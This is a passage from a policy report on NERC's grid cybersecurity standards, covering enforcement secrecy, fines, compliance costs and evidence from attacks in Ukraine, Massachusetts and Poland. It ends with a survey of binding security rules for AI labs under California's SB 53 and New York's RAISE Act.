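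The two staffs abandoned the proposal in September 2020 and chose a more secretive policy than the one the critics had attacked. NERC now asks FERC to treat every CIP violation filing as protected infrastructure information, a category exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and it no longer publishes even redacted versions. This secrecy applies only to the security rules. NERC still publishes notices about its other standards, and one of them (NERC, 2022) names Duke Energy Progress and Duke Energy Florida.

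The case for secrecy is strong while a weakness is still open, but much less convincing some years later, when the company has replaced the equipment or fixed the fault. Publishing names after a delay would meet most of the security concern, although a badly run company may have new weaknesses of the same kind. The present policy also makes the regime harder to judge, because outsiders can see NERC's totals but not the size of recent CIP fines or whether the companies that paid them improved.

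### Fines, publicity and the cost of repairs

Enforcement can discourage violations by fining a company, embarrassing it, or making it carry out expensive repairs under supervision. Grid regulators fine few violators, and since 2020 they have deliberately withheld violators' names from the public. But every enforcement track, from the compliance exception to the full notice of penalty, includes repairs.

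A hypothetical case shows the limits of relying on repairs. Suppose a company saves $900,000 by going without a $300,000-a-year control for three years. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine and other extra costs would have to exceed $1.8 million for the omission to lose money on average. The cost of installing the control afterwards doesn't count towards that sum, because the company was already required to pay for it. Duke's average of $79,000 per violation would be far too low, though many of those violations probably saved very little. The $2.7 million fine over the contractor's data would have been enough. The same arithmetic would apply to fines for AI labs.

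Repairs can still penalize a company when they go beyond adding the missing control. A company-wide overhaul takes up managers' time for years and may cost much more than the fine. A poor compliance record can also lead to more frequent and more thorough audits. But utilities with regulated prices can often recover reasonable security spending from their customers, whereas regulators generally make shareholders bear the fines. For those utilities, a fine therefore deters more than repairs that cost the same amount.

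Much higher fines could discourage companies from finding and reporting their own violations. Regulators learn of most violations from the companies that commit them, and those companies report freely partly because they expect lenient treatment. If every late patch brought a $100,000 fine, some would look less hard for late patches. Regulators could limit this effect by keeping minor self-reports free of fines and reserving heavy penalties for concealment, repeated failures and serious violations that auditors had to find themselves. The existing guidelines allow for most of this, but because the CIP notices are confidential, the public can't check how consistently regulators do it.

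## Whether compliance has made the grid more secure

A clean audit shows that a company followed the CIP standards and kept the records to prove it. It is weaker evidence of how well the company would cope with an intruder. Researchers have interviewed dozens of people in the industry about the standards. Many of those interviewed complain about the paperwork but believe the rules improved security, though nobody appears to have measured the effect.

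### How compliance and security come apart

Compliance means meeting the text of a standard and having the evidence to satisfy an auditor. Security means being able to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. A safeguard can be compliant, secure, both or neither.

The standards work best when they make a company add a safeguard it needed. *The Effect of North American Electric Reliability Corporation Critical Infrastructure Protection Standards* (Ladendorff, 2014), a doctoral dissertation based on interviews, reports that some utilities had no firewalls until the rules required them. Many also had not kept their office and control networks separate, so an intruder who took over an office computer might then reach grid equipment. Utilities that separated the two networks became compliant and more secure.

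A utility can also comply on paper without protecting much. One of Ladendorff's participants described auditors who rejected a utility's good account of how it protected its equipment because they wanted a document that repeated the wording of the standard. Utilities that copied the standard often passed, though the copied text didn't explain how they protected anything.

Some good security measures violate the CIP standards or draw objections from auditors. A former auditor told Sahin and colleagues that CIP-007's password rule does not allow passphrases, which security specialists now tend to prefer and which are longer but less complex than passwords. A 30-letter lowercase phrase would fail because it has only one type of character, while "Summer24" would pass. Ladendorff also heard about a company with unusually sophisticated network protection that NERC's auditors did not understand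 and wanted removed. The company needed six months to convince them that it was the best protection available.

Pacific Gas and Electric was fined $2.7 million because its server records were exposed on the internet, a failure of both compliance and security.

A large utility has thousands of safeguards, so it probably has examples of all four cases. Its number of violations is therefore a poor measure of its security. The number can fall merely because the utility keeps better records.

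### What a real test would need

To find out how much the standards helped, a researcher would have to compare companies under the rules with similar companies outside them, before and after the rules began. The researcher would also have to measure security directly, for example by timing how long a company takes to notice an intruder.

There is no obvious comparison group, because the rules have covered the most important parts of the grid since 2008. Other industries are one possibility. *An Improvised Patchwork* (Atkins and Lawson, 2021) draws on interviews with more than 40 people about cybersecurity policy for power, pipelines, finance and other sectors, which the US government regulates to varying degrees. But banks and utilities differ in much more than their rules, so if banks turned out to be more secure, the reason might be their money or their long experience with fraud.

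The 1,500-megawatt threshold could offer a closer comparison. A control centre that runs 1,400 megawatts of generation is much like one that runs 1,600, but only the larger one has to meet most of the detailed requirements. With the owners' permission, a researcher could have the same hired testers try to break into both and record how far they got. The comparison could be biased, though, because some owners may have stayed below the threshold on purpose, and those owners may also care less about security.

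Few measurements of grid security exist from before the rules. The investigators of the 2003 blackout looked at security in only a handful of companies. Regulators could get a better baseline for the duty to monitor activity inside networks, which begins in October 2028. They could test now how quickly companies detect a simulated intrusion, then repeat the test once the duty is in force.

Researchers cannot tell whether the rules work just by counting successful attacks, because serious ones are too rare. Suppose 600 utilities are under the rules and 600 similar ones are not. Over ten years, 1 per cent of the unregulated utilities suffer a serious intrusion, and the rules cut that risk in half. The expected count is then six intrusions in the unregulated group and three in the regulated group. But if the rules had no effect and nine intrusions fell at random across the two groups, the regulated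 group would still have three or fewer about a quarter of the time, so this result would be only weak evidence that the rules work.

Smaller incidents are more common, but the counts are unreliable. Raun (2023), in *Fiddling with the Switch*, explains that a revision of CIP-008 required companies to report attempted break-ins as well as actual ones, so totals from before and after it cannot be compared. All 22 people in Sahin and colleagues' study said it was unclear which incidents a company had to report. One noted that a utility may see thousands of attempts a day and could report "a bunch of noises" or nothing. Eight said utilities hesitate to report promptly because they do not trust the agencies that receive the reports.

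Much of the remaining evidence is confidential. NERC does not publish the details of CIP violations, and utilities have good reason not to disclose tests of their own defences. Gaffney (2019), a grid security campaigner, told FERC that hiding violators' names was an "overwhelming contributor to the lack of urgency" about the problem. Outsiders can't check that claim without the confidential data. FERC could give a few vetted researchers access to it and let them publish only totals, which would protect individual companies and still allow a proper study.

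Nobody appears to have published a quantitative study of the standards' effect on security. Ladendorff found no earlier research on how they affect the grid's reliability, and Sahin and colleagues, who reviewed the literature eleven years later, named no study that measured outcomes. The best available evidence is what people in the industry say.

### What 22 insiders reported

Sahin and colleagues held their interviews from May to July 2024. They advertised on LinkedIn and through email groups for grid administrators, approached people they knew, and asked everyone they contacted to pass the invitation on. They did not pay participants. One researcher conducted all the interviews by video, each lasting about an hour. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into themes, with an average agreement score of 0.91, and resolved their differences. Interviews after the 14th added no new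 themes.

The participants had worked with the standards for an average of 15 years, and most had done so in more than one role. Nineteen had put the standards into practice, usually at a utility. Eleven had helped draft them, and ten had been consultants. The eight who had been auditors had all worked in at least one other role too.

| What participants reported | Number out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The standards provide a baseline of security | 22 |
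| Preparing for an audit takes a great deal of time | 22 |
| Shortages of money and staff hold back implementation | 18 |
| Fines are essential to make companies comply | 17 |
| Rigid rules go out of date and can lead to insecure practices | 16 |
| Some utilities take staff off operations and maintenance to prepare for audits | 16 |
| Some auditors know too little about control systems | 16 |
| The standards have no tolerance for small faults | 14 |
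| Fines are too weak to deter violations | 12 |
| Audit preparation takes more effort than its security value justifies | 10 |

The researchers adapted their questions to each person's experience, so the counts show only how many people made a point. The 12 who did not call audit preparation a poor use of effort may have disagreed, or the subject may not have come up in that form. Sahin and colleagues say the findings illustrate the industry's experience but do not represent it statistically. They were also looking for problems to fix, so their study contains far more detail about the standards' faults than about their benefits.

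Participants all agreed that the standards provide a baseline, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. They had built careers around the standards, and people who thought the standards worthless may have been less likely to volunteer. Calling the standards a baseline is also modest praise. One participant, who had worked as an implementer and consultant, called them the best available and said that they give a company "a place to start from".

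Several complaints were about effort spent on the wrong things. Software suppliers often do not distinguish security patches from ordinary updates, so a utility's staff have to sort them by hand and document the result every 35 days. A participant who had held all four roles called this probably the industry's biggest waste of time. Another knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. Nine participants described rehearsing for audits. One consultant played a hostile auditor, then an overly friendly one, to teach staff not to say more than they should. Such rehearsals may help a company avoid a violation without making its systems any harder to break into.

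Regulators close most minor cases without a fine. The burden of zero tolerance comes from recording, reporting and correcting every lapse, however small. Ten participants wanted enforcement to be based on a company's overall security and to allow for minor lapses. This would save effort but require more judgement from auditors, and most participants thought some auditors lacked the necessary knowledge.

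People have an obvious motive to complain about audits that make work for them, so the answers on fines are more surprising. Most participants had worked for companies that pay the fines and had little motive to ask for heavier ones, yet 17 called fines essential and 12 thought they were not strong enough. One participant remembered that the $10 million fine against Duke had caught the attention of other utilities. However, some participants had also been auditors, and engineers who want a bigger security budget may welcome fines that frighten the board.

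### Opinions on whether the grid improved

Ten years earlier, Ladendorff had asked more directly whether the standards had affected the reliability of the bulk power system. Of the 13 people she interviewed by telephone, seven thought the effect was positive, four thought it was negative, one was neutral and one did not know.

The dissertation's summary lists improved reliability as a theme. Seven of 13 participants is a thin basis for that, since one different answer would have removed the majority. Recruitment may also have skewed the sample. Ladendorff first recruited through the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association for utilities, and found one volunteer, who later withdrew. She then opened the study to consultants and contractors, who made up six of the final 13. Other people dropped out before their interviews, one on legal advice. The people most afraid of regulators may therefore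 be missing, and it is unknown how they would have answered.

The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. Those who saw an improvement mentioned firewalls, separated networks and greater awareness of security. One thought small utilities were no longer the weak links they had been. Of the four who gave a negative answer, only two described harm. One said utilities had taken their best people off important equipment to fill in paperwork, and the other said compliance had taken money from reliability and customer service. A third thought severe weather was a much greater danger than hackers. The fourth said growing threats, not the standards, had driven improvements at the company. The last two answers suggest only that the standards made little difference.

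Reliability also differs from security. When Ladendorff asked about unplanned outages after companies had put the standards in place, only one participant reported any, and bad weather had caused them. These answers do not show that the defences worked because, as another participant observed, the grid had not yet faced a cyberattack large enough to test them.

Ladendorff returned to the subject in an article for Idaho National Laboratory, *The effect of the NERC CIP standards*. Ladendorff noted that companies had spent considerable money and effort, and that people commonly assumed the grid had become more secure as a result, but asked whether data supported this assumption or whether it was "only speculation".

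Clark-Ginsberg and Slayton, who also wrote the study of how regulators and utilities developed expertise together, asked more broadly what regulation can do about risks in complex systems. Companies that create these risks tend to ignore them because the harm is spread across many people and may not arrive for years. *Regulation and Power Grid Resilience*, the project description from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), says the researchers sought interviews and survey answers from technical experts, compliance officers and regulators in the United States and abroad. They promised confidentiality and kept their questions general to avoid collecting sensitive information. The Department of Homeland Security funded the work.

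*Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (Clark-Ginsberg, 2019) reports that the standards reduced many but not all cybersecurity risks, and "at times may have worsened them". It concludes that regulation may be a useful way to manage such risks despite its flaws. When Sahin and colleagues describe this study, they mention the reduced risks and better preparedness but not the possible harm. They also cite Ladendorff as evidence that the standards created a baseline culture of security, without mentioning that only seven of her 13 participants saw an improvement in reliability. Readers who rely on such summaries may think the evidence is more favourable than it is.

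### What compliance costs

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of the costs either. Most of the available figures are the recollections of Ladendorff's participants, from a time when the rules were less extensive than they are now:

- More than $500,000 in one year, at one company, for a single standard.
- More than $10 million at one company for CIP-002 alone, the standard on identifying important systems.
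- More than $15 million at one company to put the whole set of standards in place.
- Tens of millions of dollars at large utilities, over three to four years.

Staffing varied just as widely. One participant estimated that small utilities used three to five people to implement the standards, medium-sized ones six to eight, and large ones dozens. A company with more than 600,000 customers had over 50 people working on its programme.

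These figures combine spending on protective equipment, such as firewalls, with spending on compliance paperwork, which does not itself stop attackers. One participant described companies that could not find $50,000 to upgrade a control system but spent $100,000 on documentation controls.

Costs also weigh more heavily on small companies, which have fewer customers to share them. One of Sahin and colleagues' participants pointed to the small generators that can restart the grid after a total blackout. He argued that the expense of meeting the full standards could put them out of business and leave the grid less reliable. Companies in several industries also have to satisfy more than one regulator. In discussions reported in GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), some industry representatives complained that overlapping federal rules create redundant work.

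Even an accurate total would not show whether the money was well spent. Suppose 100 large utilities each spent $15 million, for a total of $1.5 billion, and a blackout like that of 2003 would cost $6 billion. The spending would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of one such blackout by 25 percentage points. If it reduced the chance by only 5 points, it would need $1.2 billion in other benefits to break even. No existing study shows which of these cases is closer to the truth.

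### Changing equipment to escape the rules

Avoidance came up in more of Ladendorff's interviews than any other theme. Seven of the 13 participants said companies had removed or changed equipment so that the standards would not apply to it.

Much of this involved network connections. Under the version of the standards then in force, equipment that used internet-style protocols could fall under the rules, while equipment with simpler connections did not. Some companies calculated that changing the connection would be cheaper than complying. They replaced fibre-optic and network cables with serial links, an older technology that usually connects one device directly to another. Some large utilities removed upgrades they had only recently completed, and others sold equipment.

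The effect on security was mixed. A serial link gives a distant attacker fewer ways in, so a company that installed one to avoid paperwork may have made itself safer. But it also gave up some of the protections that come with newer equipment. The participant who was neutral about the standards thought the harm from such choices cancelled out the benefit of separating office and control networks.

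The current standards keep part of this incentive, since some requirements for medium-rated systems apply only to those reachable from outside networks. This is partly sensible, because such systems are more exposed to attackers and need more protection. But it can also discourage a company from installing a modern connection that would help it monitor its equipment.

Fear of being fined for violations could also hurt security by discouraging testing. At one utility, the compliance group cancelled a security exercise because it might reveal a weakness that the company would have to report. A participant objected that the company could not fix weaknesses it was not allowed to look for, but the group would not change its mind.

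### A higher minimum or more paperwork

According to CISAC, supporters say the standards increased awareness of risk and the resources for reducing it, while critics call them expensive box-ticking exercises that draw attention and money away from real security.

The supporters' view depends on what companies would have done without the rules, and there are good reasons to think that many would have done less. Malashenko and Villareal's paper on the role of state regulators explains that utilities often lack a business case for spending more on cybersecurity than minimal compliance requires. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation* argues that decades of relying on voluntary measures left important systems vulnerable in many sectors. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues assert that regular audits impose a discipline that voluntary standards do not, but offer no measurements. The firewalls that companies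 installed only after the rules were introduced are more direct evidence.

But companies would have made some improvements without the standards. Cyberattacks became more common and better known after 2008, and security products improved. The company that told Ladendorff it was already strengthening its defences was probably not the only one. Comparing the grid in 2008 with the grid today would therefore overstate the standards' effect.

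The critics' view depends on what employees would otherwise have been doing. The evidence that companies moved people to compliance work is fairly strong. A consultant told Ladendorff that one large utility moved its entire control-system security staff to compliance for about 18 months and put its other security improvements on hold. Sixteen of Sahin and colleagues' participants said that some utilities still pull people from their normal work for audits. If those people would have been fixing serious weaknesses, the loss was large.

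Some of the paperwork is useful for security, however. A utility that has to list its devices may find one that nobody has been maintaining, and a technician has to look at a patch before recording a decision about it. Companies also hired new people to comply, so some of the paperwork took no time from the existing security team. The critics have a stronger case against work that serves only the audit, such as rehearsing answers or rewriting a good procedure in the words of the standard.

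Several findings fit both views. Ladendorff's participants generally said that more people worked on cybersecurity after the standards than before. Supporters can point to the extra staff, and critics can ask how many of them spend their time collecting evidence for audits. Companies may have needed the threat of fines before they would invest in security, but the same threat encourages them to invest in whatever an auditor will check. Malashenko and Villareal's point that the business case for security is missing explains both why companies needed a minimum standard and why many do no more than it requires. Six years after the standards became mandatory, *Plotting a More Confident Course* (Bucci and Bochman, 2014) described growing concern among legislators and regulators that utility executives were doing too little. Either the minimum was too low, or compliance had given executives the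 impression that they had done enough.

The two views are easier to reconcile if the value of the rules depends on how well defended a utility already was. A utility with few defences had much to gain from a list of basic safeguards, even a clumsy one. A utility with a capable security team gained less and had to spend some of that team's time proving what it had done. Size is only a rough guide to how much a utility stood to gain, because large utilities had also mixed their office and control networks, and some small ones had little that needed protecting.

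One of Ladendorff's participants thought it easy to show that the standards had helped in their early years, but doubted that they were still improving security in 2014. In *How can we effectively regulate grid security?*, Alrich wants a new compliance regime so that people can continue to see the standards as a powerful force for improvement. These views are consistent with each other and with most of the interviews. A utility that had no firewall in 2008 gained a lot when the rules made it install one, but the fifth audit of that firewall adds much less, though it may take just as many hours to prepare for.

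## Baseline standards against state-level attackers

According to *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025), no cyberattack had cut off electricity to customers in North America as of December 2025. Ball heads the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), the division of NERC that circulates security warnings. But hackers linked to the Chinese government spent most of a year inside a small American utility's network, and attackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine. The CIP standards help against such attackers only where they apply, and they were not designed to be enough on their own.

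### A list of safeguards or a named attacker

A baseline standard specifies the safeguards a company must have, whereas a design-basis threat describes an attacker the company must be able to defeat by whatever means work.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear power plants to protect themselves against a "design-basis threat", which includes a cyberattack and an assault by a well-trained, armed group whose members are willing to die and may have an insider's help. The details, such as how many attackers to expect, are secret. The same 2005 law that made grid standards binding requires mock attacks to test each plant's guards at least every three years.

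A plant could pass an audit by having every fence and camera on a list and still lose to the mock attackers in a design-basis test. However, the value of a design-basis threat depends on which attacker it assumes, and the nuclear rules do not require a plant's owner to defend it against an enemy state, which is the government's job.

RAND also defines its security levels for AI labs by the attackers a lab can withstand, but no CIP standard describes the hackers that a control centre must be able to keep out. Auditors do not hire anyone to try to break in, either. The physical security standard, CIP-014, comes closest because it requires owners of important substations to assess the threat of attack. But each owner makes its own assessment, so the standard sets no common attacker for them to defend against.

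People in the industry describe the standards as a baseline too. Ball calls them a "universal foundation", and Lotto (2026), of the American Public Power Association, told Congress that they are "a floor, not a ceiling". The E-ISAC does teach the design-basis method in voluntary workshops on physical security, and has held more than 25 of them since 2017. In these workshops, utilities decide which consequences they could not accept, then work out which upgrades would prevent them.

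A binding version would be hard to apply to the whole grid. The United States has only a few dozen nuclear power sites, all with armed guards, but thousands of unstaffed substations. Testers would also need to be careful with live control equipment, since a realistic simulated attack could cause an outage. A design-basis rule for only the largest control centres would be more practical.

### Ukraine in 2015

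On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of systems at several Ukrainian distribution companies, opened circuit breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers had emailed infected documents to staff and then spent months inside the companies' networks. The attackers stole passwords from the office network and used them to get into the control systems.

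In an analysis for the training organisation SANS, Ted Gutierrez went through the attack stage by stage and looked for CIP requirements that might have helped.

| What the attackers did | CIP measures that might have helped |
|---|---|
| Emailed infected documents to staff | Security training and malware controls |
| Entered the control network with stolen passwords | An intermediate computer for remote users and a second login factor |
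| Opened breakers through the operators' own software | Turning off remote-access services that nobody needs |
| Disabled communications devices with false updates | Checks for unauthorised changes |
| Wrecked computers to slow the recovery | Tested response plans, backups and spare parts |

The second login factor is probably the most important of these, because the attackers could not have logged in with the stolen passwords alone. The email defences are less certain to have helped, because the infected computers were on the office network and the CIP standards would probably not have covered them. Gutierrez also found a gap in the standards. The attackers cut a site's backup power to hamper its recovery, but CIP auditors pay little attention to backup power systems outside the protected network boundary.

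Gutierrez concludes only that similar measures might have slowed the attackers or led them into a mistake that someone would have noticed. Safeguards are easy to match to an attack afterwards, and attackers with months to prepare might have found another way in. Gutierrez also had a professional interest in the standards, since he managed SANS's CIP products and co-wrote its course on them.

The main limit is that the whole attack took place on the distribution network. The CIP standards do not cover most US distribution systems, so they would usually not have required a US utility attacked in the same way to have any of the safeguards in the table. For a US regulator, the attack is therefore mainly a warning about systems outside the standards. A second attack, in 2016, tripped breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, the kind of site that the standards generally do cover.

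### Volt Typhoon in Massachusetts

On a Friday in November 2023, Nick Lawler, the manager of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, got a phone call from someone who said he was from the FBI. The caller said Chinese hackers had broken into the utility, which serves two towns in Massachusetts, and asked him to click on a link. Lawler suspected a scam. According to the American Public Power Association, he was still not convinced when federal agents arrived at his office on Monday.

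The hackers belonged to Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. Littleton was one of about 200 victims the FBI had identified. *Written Testimony of Patrick C. Miller* (2025) explains that the group seems to want lasting access, so that China could disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis, especially one over Taiwan. Its members mostly use administrative tools already on the victim's computers, so a scan for malicious software may find nothing.

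Miller, a consultant who was the first CIP auditor, says more than 300 days passed before discovery. The weaknesses were ordinary. An outside contractor had not installed a firewall patch. The utility did not regularly change the passwords on important systems, and anyone with an administrator's login could reach the whole network.

Accounts differ on how far the intruders got. Miller told a congressional commission that they had entered the control systems. Dragos, the security company whose sensors helped confirm the intrusion, reports that they were active "close to" those systems and had broken in to collect data on them. A summary in MITRE's *Dark Reading* says they were kept out of the control network because the utility's networks were separated. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Lawler's account of an open network, or with Dragos's finding that office and control traffic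 shared a network. The intruders could probably have reached control equipment, but none of these accounts describes them operating any.

The CIP standards almost certainly did not apply to Lawler's utility, which runs no power plants and is not part of the bulk electric system. The few exceptions for distribution equipment are unlikely to apply to a utility that serves two small towns. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about whether the standards work.

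Being covered by the standards might not have helped Littleton much either. Leaving a patch off its firewall for a year would have broken the 35-day rule if the firewall protected a medium-rated control centre, but would have been legal if it protected a low-rated system. The 90-day minimum for keeping logs would also have been too short, since the records of the first seven months could have been gone by the time the FBI called.

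Most of the help came from outside the regulatory system. The FBI found the intrusion, and sensors installed under a programme backed by the Energy Department showed where the intruders were going. Homeland Security officials wanted to keep watching them, so the utility had to leave its network exposed for about another month. It then rebuilt the network from scratch with free help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

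### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team, describes the aim as purely destructive. At the farms, the attackers disabled the equipment that let grid operators monitor and control the sites remotely, but electricity generation continued. Even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid, according to CERT Polska's analysis. At the heating plant, intruders had been active for months, but security software blocked their attempt to wipe its computers.

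CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heating plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff responded quickly, and residents did not lose their heating. The attackers got in through a private mobile network set up so that any device on it could contact any other. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack that used this route, though it found that the same configuration is common in Poland.

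CERT Polska linked the December attacks to a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). In July 2026 the UK and the European Union also blamed the FSB (SC Media, *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB*, 2026).

At the farms, the attackers exploited remote access that required only a password and many devices that still had their factory passwords. The CIP standards address both problems, but mainly for systems rated high or medium. In the United States, smaller wind and solar farms are usually outside the standards altogether, and larger ones often have only low-rated systems. The new requirements for low-rated systems will make companies authenticate remote users, but do not include a second login factor. So a similar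 attack could succeed at many American sites without any company violating the standards. CISA urged American operators to study the Polish report, according to CyberScoop.

The second heating plant is a harder case for any list of safeguards, because a list could hardly have covered a route that nobody had seen used. A broader duty to control every connection into the network would have covered that route, although the owner might still have overlooked it.

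Two other cases from 2026 are less well documented. A small British power facility shut down for four days in July after an attack by hackers linked to Iran (Jones (2026), in *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack*). Officials did not name the facility, so it is impossible to tell whether CIP-style rules would have covered it. In August, US authorities disrupted a years-long Chinese-backed campaign whose targets included power companies and the Energy Department. The hackers worked through compromised internet-connected devices, according to Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*.

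In Ukraine, in Littleton and at the Polish farms, state-level attackers got in through weaknesses that a good baseline would have reduced. Baseline standards are therefore more useful against states than their name suggests. But these attackers may have used easy routes because they were available. A state could spend more time and money getting into a well-defended control centre, and we can't tell from these cases how a CIP-compliant centre would hold up.

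### The 2019 government review

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already questioned whether the standards covered enough of the grid. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* also found that the standards did not fully address the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2020 FERC opened an inquiry into three possible gaps: protecting data, detecting unusual activity, and limiting the damage once an attack is under way.

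GAO's other concern was the 1,500-megawatt threshold, which FERC had approved based on an analysis that did not consider a coordinated attack on targets in different places. GAO's *Preparing for Evolving Cybersecurity Threats Facing the U.S. Electric Grid* (2019) points out that attackers could choose several systems that each fall below the threshold. Four control centres with 1,400 megawatts each, for example, would together give an attacker 5,600 megawatts, nearly four times the threshold. In a passage quoted in Federal Times' *Is there a plan to protect the electric grid from cyberattacks* (2019), GAO also warned that a scattered attack could be harder to respond to than a local one.

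GAO recommended that FERC consider bringing the standards closer to the NIST framework. It also recommended that FERC study the risk of a coordinated attack and then decide whether to change the threshold. It asked the Energy Department for a plan to carry out the national cybersecurity strategy for the grid, including a full assessment of the risks. Both agencies agreed with the recommendations.

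Regulators have since addressed parts of this problem. Network monitoring under CIP-015, which begins in 2028, should improve detection at the more important sites. NERC wrote the latest controls for low-rated systems partly to counter coordinated attacks on many small sites. But the 1,500-megawatt threshold remains, and owners of low-rated systems still have no deadline for installing patches. Attackers therefore have much the same reason to look for smaller sites as they did in 2019.

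### Shared intelligence and exercises

A standard that takes years to write cannot keep up with a particular group of hackers, so utilities rely on warnings from the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). The E-ISAC has more than 1,900 member and partner organisations and monitors threats around the clock. Sharing information with it is voluntary. NERC keeps it separate from the staff who enforce the standards, because a utility that asked for help with an intrusion might otherwise worry that it was also reporting a violation.

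The most ambitious programme is the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), which the E-ISAC runs with the Energy Department. Analysts at the national laboratories look for threats in data from participating utilities and share classified and unclassified findings with them. These utilities serve more than 90 per cent of US customers. Companies and government agencies also discuss threats in classified meetings at a newer Energy Department centre.

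According to Ball, CRISP began reporting on Volt Typhoon in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA made the group public. The Littleton intrusion shows the limits of such warnings. If the intruders had been there for just over 300 days when the FBI called, they arrived around the start of 2023, after CRISP's first reports, and stayed for about six months after the public announcement. A warning is of little use to a utility that does not receive it or lacks the staff to act on it. The Energy Department has spent about $3 million a year to bring smaller utilities into CRISP, and Ball asked Congress to continue the funding.

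NERC can also issue alerts that recommend specific precautions. For higher-level alerts, companies must report their progress in carrying out those precautions. This lets NERC put some pressure on companies without waiting for a new standard.

Every two years the E-ISAC hosts GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America, where utilities and government agencies practise responding to and recovering from combined cyber and physical attacks. The eighth took place in November 2025. Earlier exercises exposed weaknesses in emergency communications, which led to a review of the tools and procedures that industry leaders would use in a crisis. GridEx is good practice for responding to an attack, but a utility can take part without learning whether a skilled intruder could get into its control centre.

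### The August 2026 equipment order

The government can also issue emergency orders to protect the grid. On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment, which he said might give foreign governments hidden access. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), lets the Secretary of Energy block the purchase, import, transfer or installation of such equipment.

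The ban applies to a transaction only after the Secretary determines that it involves a supplier connected to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and poses an undue or unacceptable risk, such as sabotage or a sudden loss of supply. The category of covered entities is based largely on US arms embargoes and includes China. The order covers hardware, software, maintenance and remote access. It includes transmission lines of 69 kilovolts and above, compared with NERC's general threshold of 100, but excludes local distribution.

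The order goes well beyond CIP-013, the supply-chain standard, which leaves buying decisions to the utility. It lets the government forbid a purchase even if the utility has already signed the contract. The government can also make utilities isolate, replace or remove equipment they already have.

Removing it all quickly would be difficult. Miller testified that 10 to 15 per cent of large American transformers are imported from China, and cited a study that found critical Chinese components in more than 90 per cent of large grid batteries. The order therefore requires the Secretary to consider reliability and the supply of secure replacements before ordering removals, and allows for a gradual timetable.

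Direct orders are faster than NERC's drafting process, but they may not last. Trump declared a similar emergency in May 2020. The next administration suspended that order in January 2021, and the emergency expired that May before the Energy Department had published any rules, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*. The new emergency will also end after a year unless the President renews it. The new order's rules are due by 24 December 2026, though it calls for them only "as needed".

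In September the Energy Department asked the public how to carry out the order. One question was whether industry standards, outside laboratories and certification bodies could do some of the work and "limit the U.S. government role in initial execution". Ampyx Cyber's *DOE's bulk-power supply chain RFI* compares this with NERC's role under section 215, but notes that the new order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which makes no provision for a private body like NERC. Ampyx Cyber expects the Energy Department to keep deciding which transactions are too risky.

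There is also a practical reason to keep them there. A laboratory can examine a device's software, and a certification body can check whether a manufacturer controls its updates properly, but neither is likely to know whether a foreign intelligence service has influence over the manufacturer. A software update can also make a device dangerous after it has passed a laboratory's tests. Industry bodies could reasonably test products and maintain approved lists, as long as the government supplies the intelligence and can withdraw an approval quickly.

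## Proposals for binding security rules at AI labs

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments to prevent the theft of AI models. California and the European Union have binding laws that touch on lab security, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three let labs choose most of their own defences. Researchers and lab executives have proposed stricter rules. NERC has separately moved to regulate large data centres, including those that run AI, because of the risks they pose to the grid.

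### What labs have to do now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

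SB 53 turns a lab's published promises into legal duties, but it doesn't say how strong the promises must be. A lab can be fined for skipping a yearly break-in test by outside experts if it promised one, but a promise of "appropriate" safeguards gives the attorney general little to enforce. The law requires no routine security audit. Labs must report critical safety incidents, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a lab that found a foreign government had copied its best model might not have to tell the state.

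California is still working out how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on the largest developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

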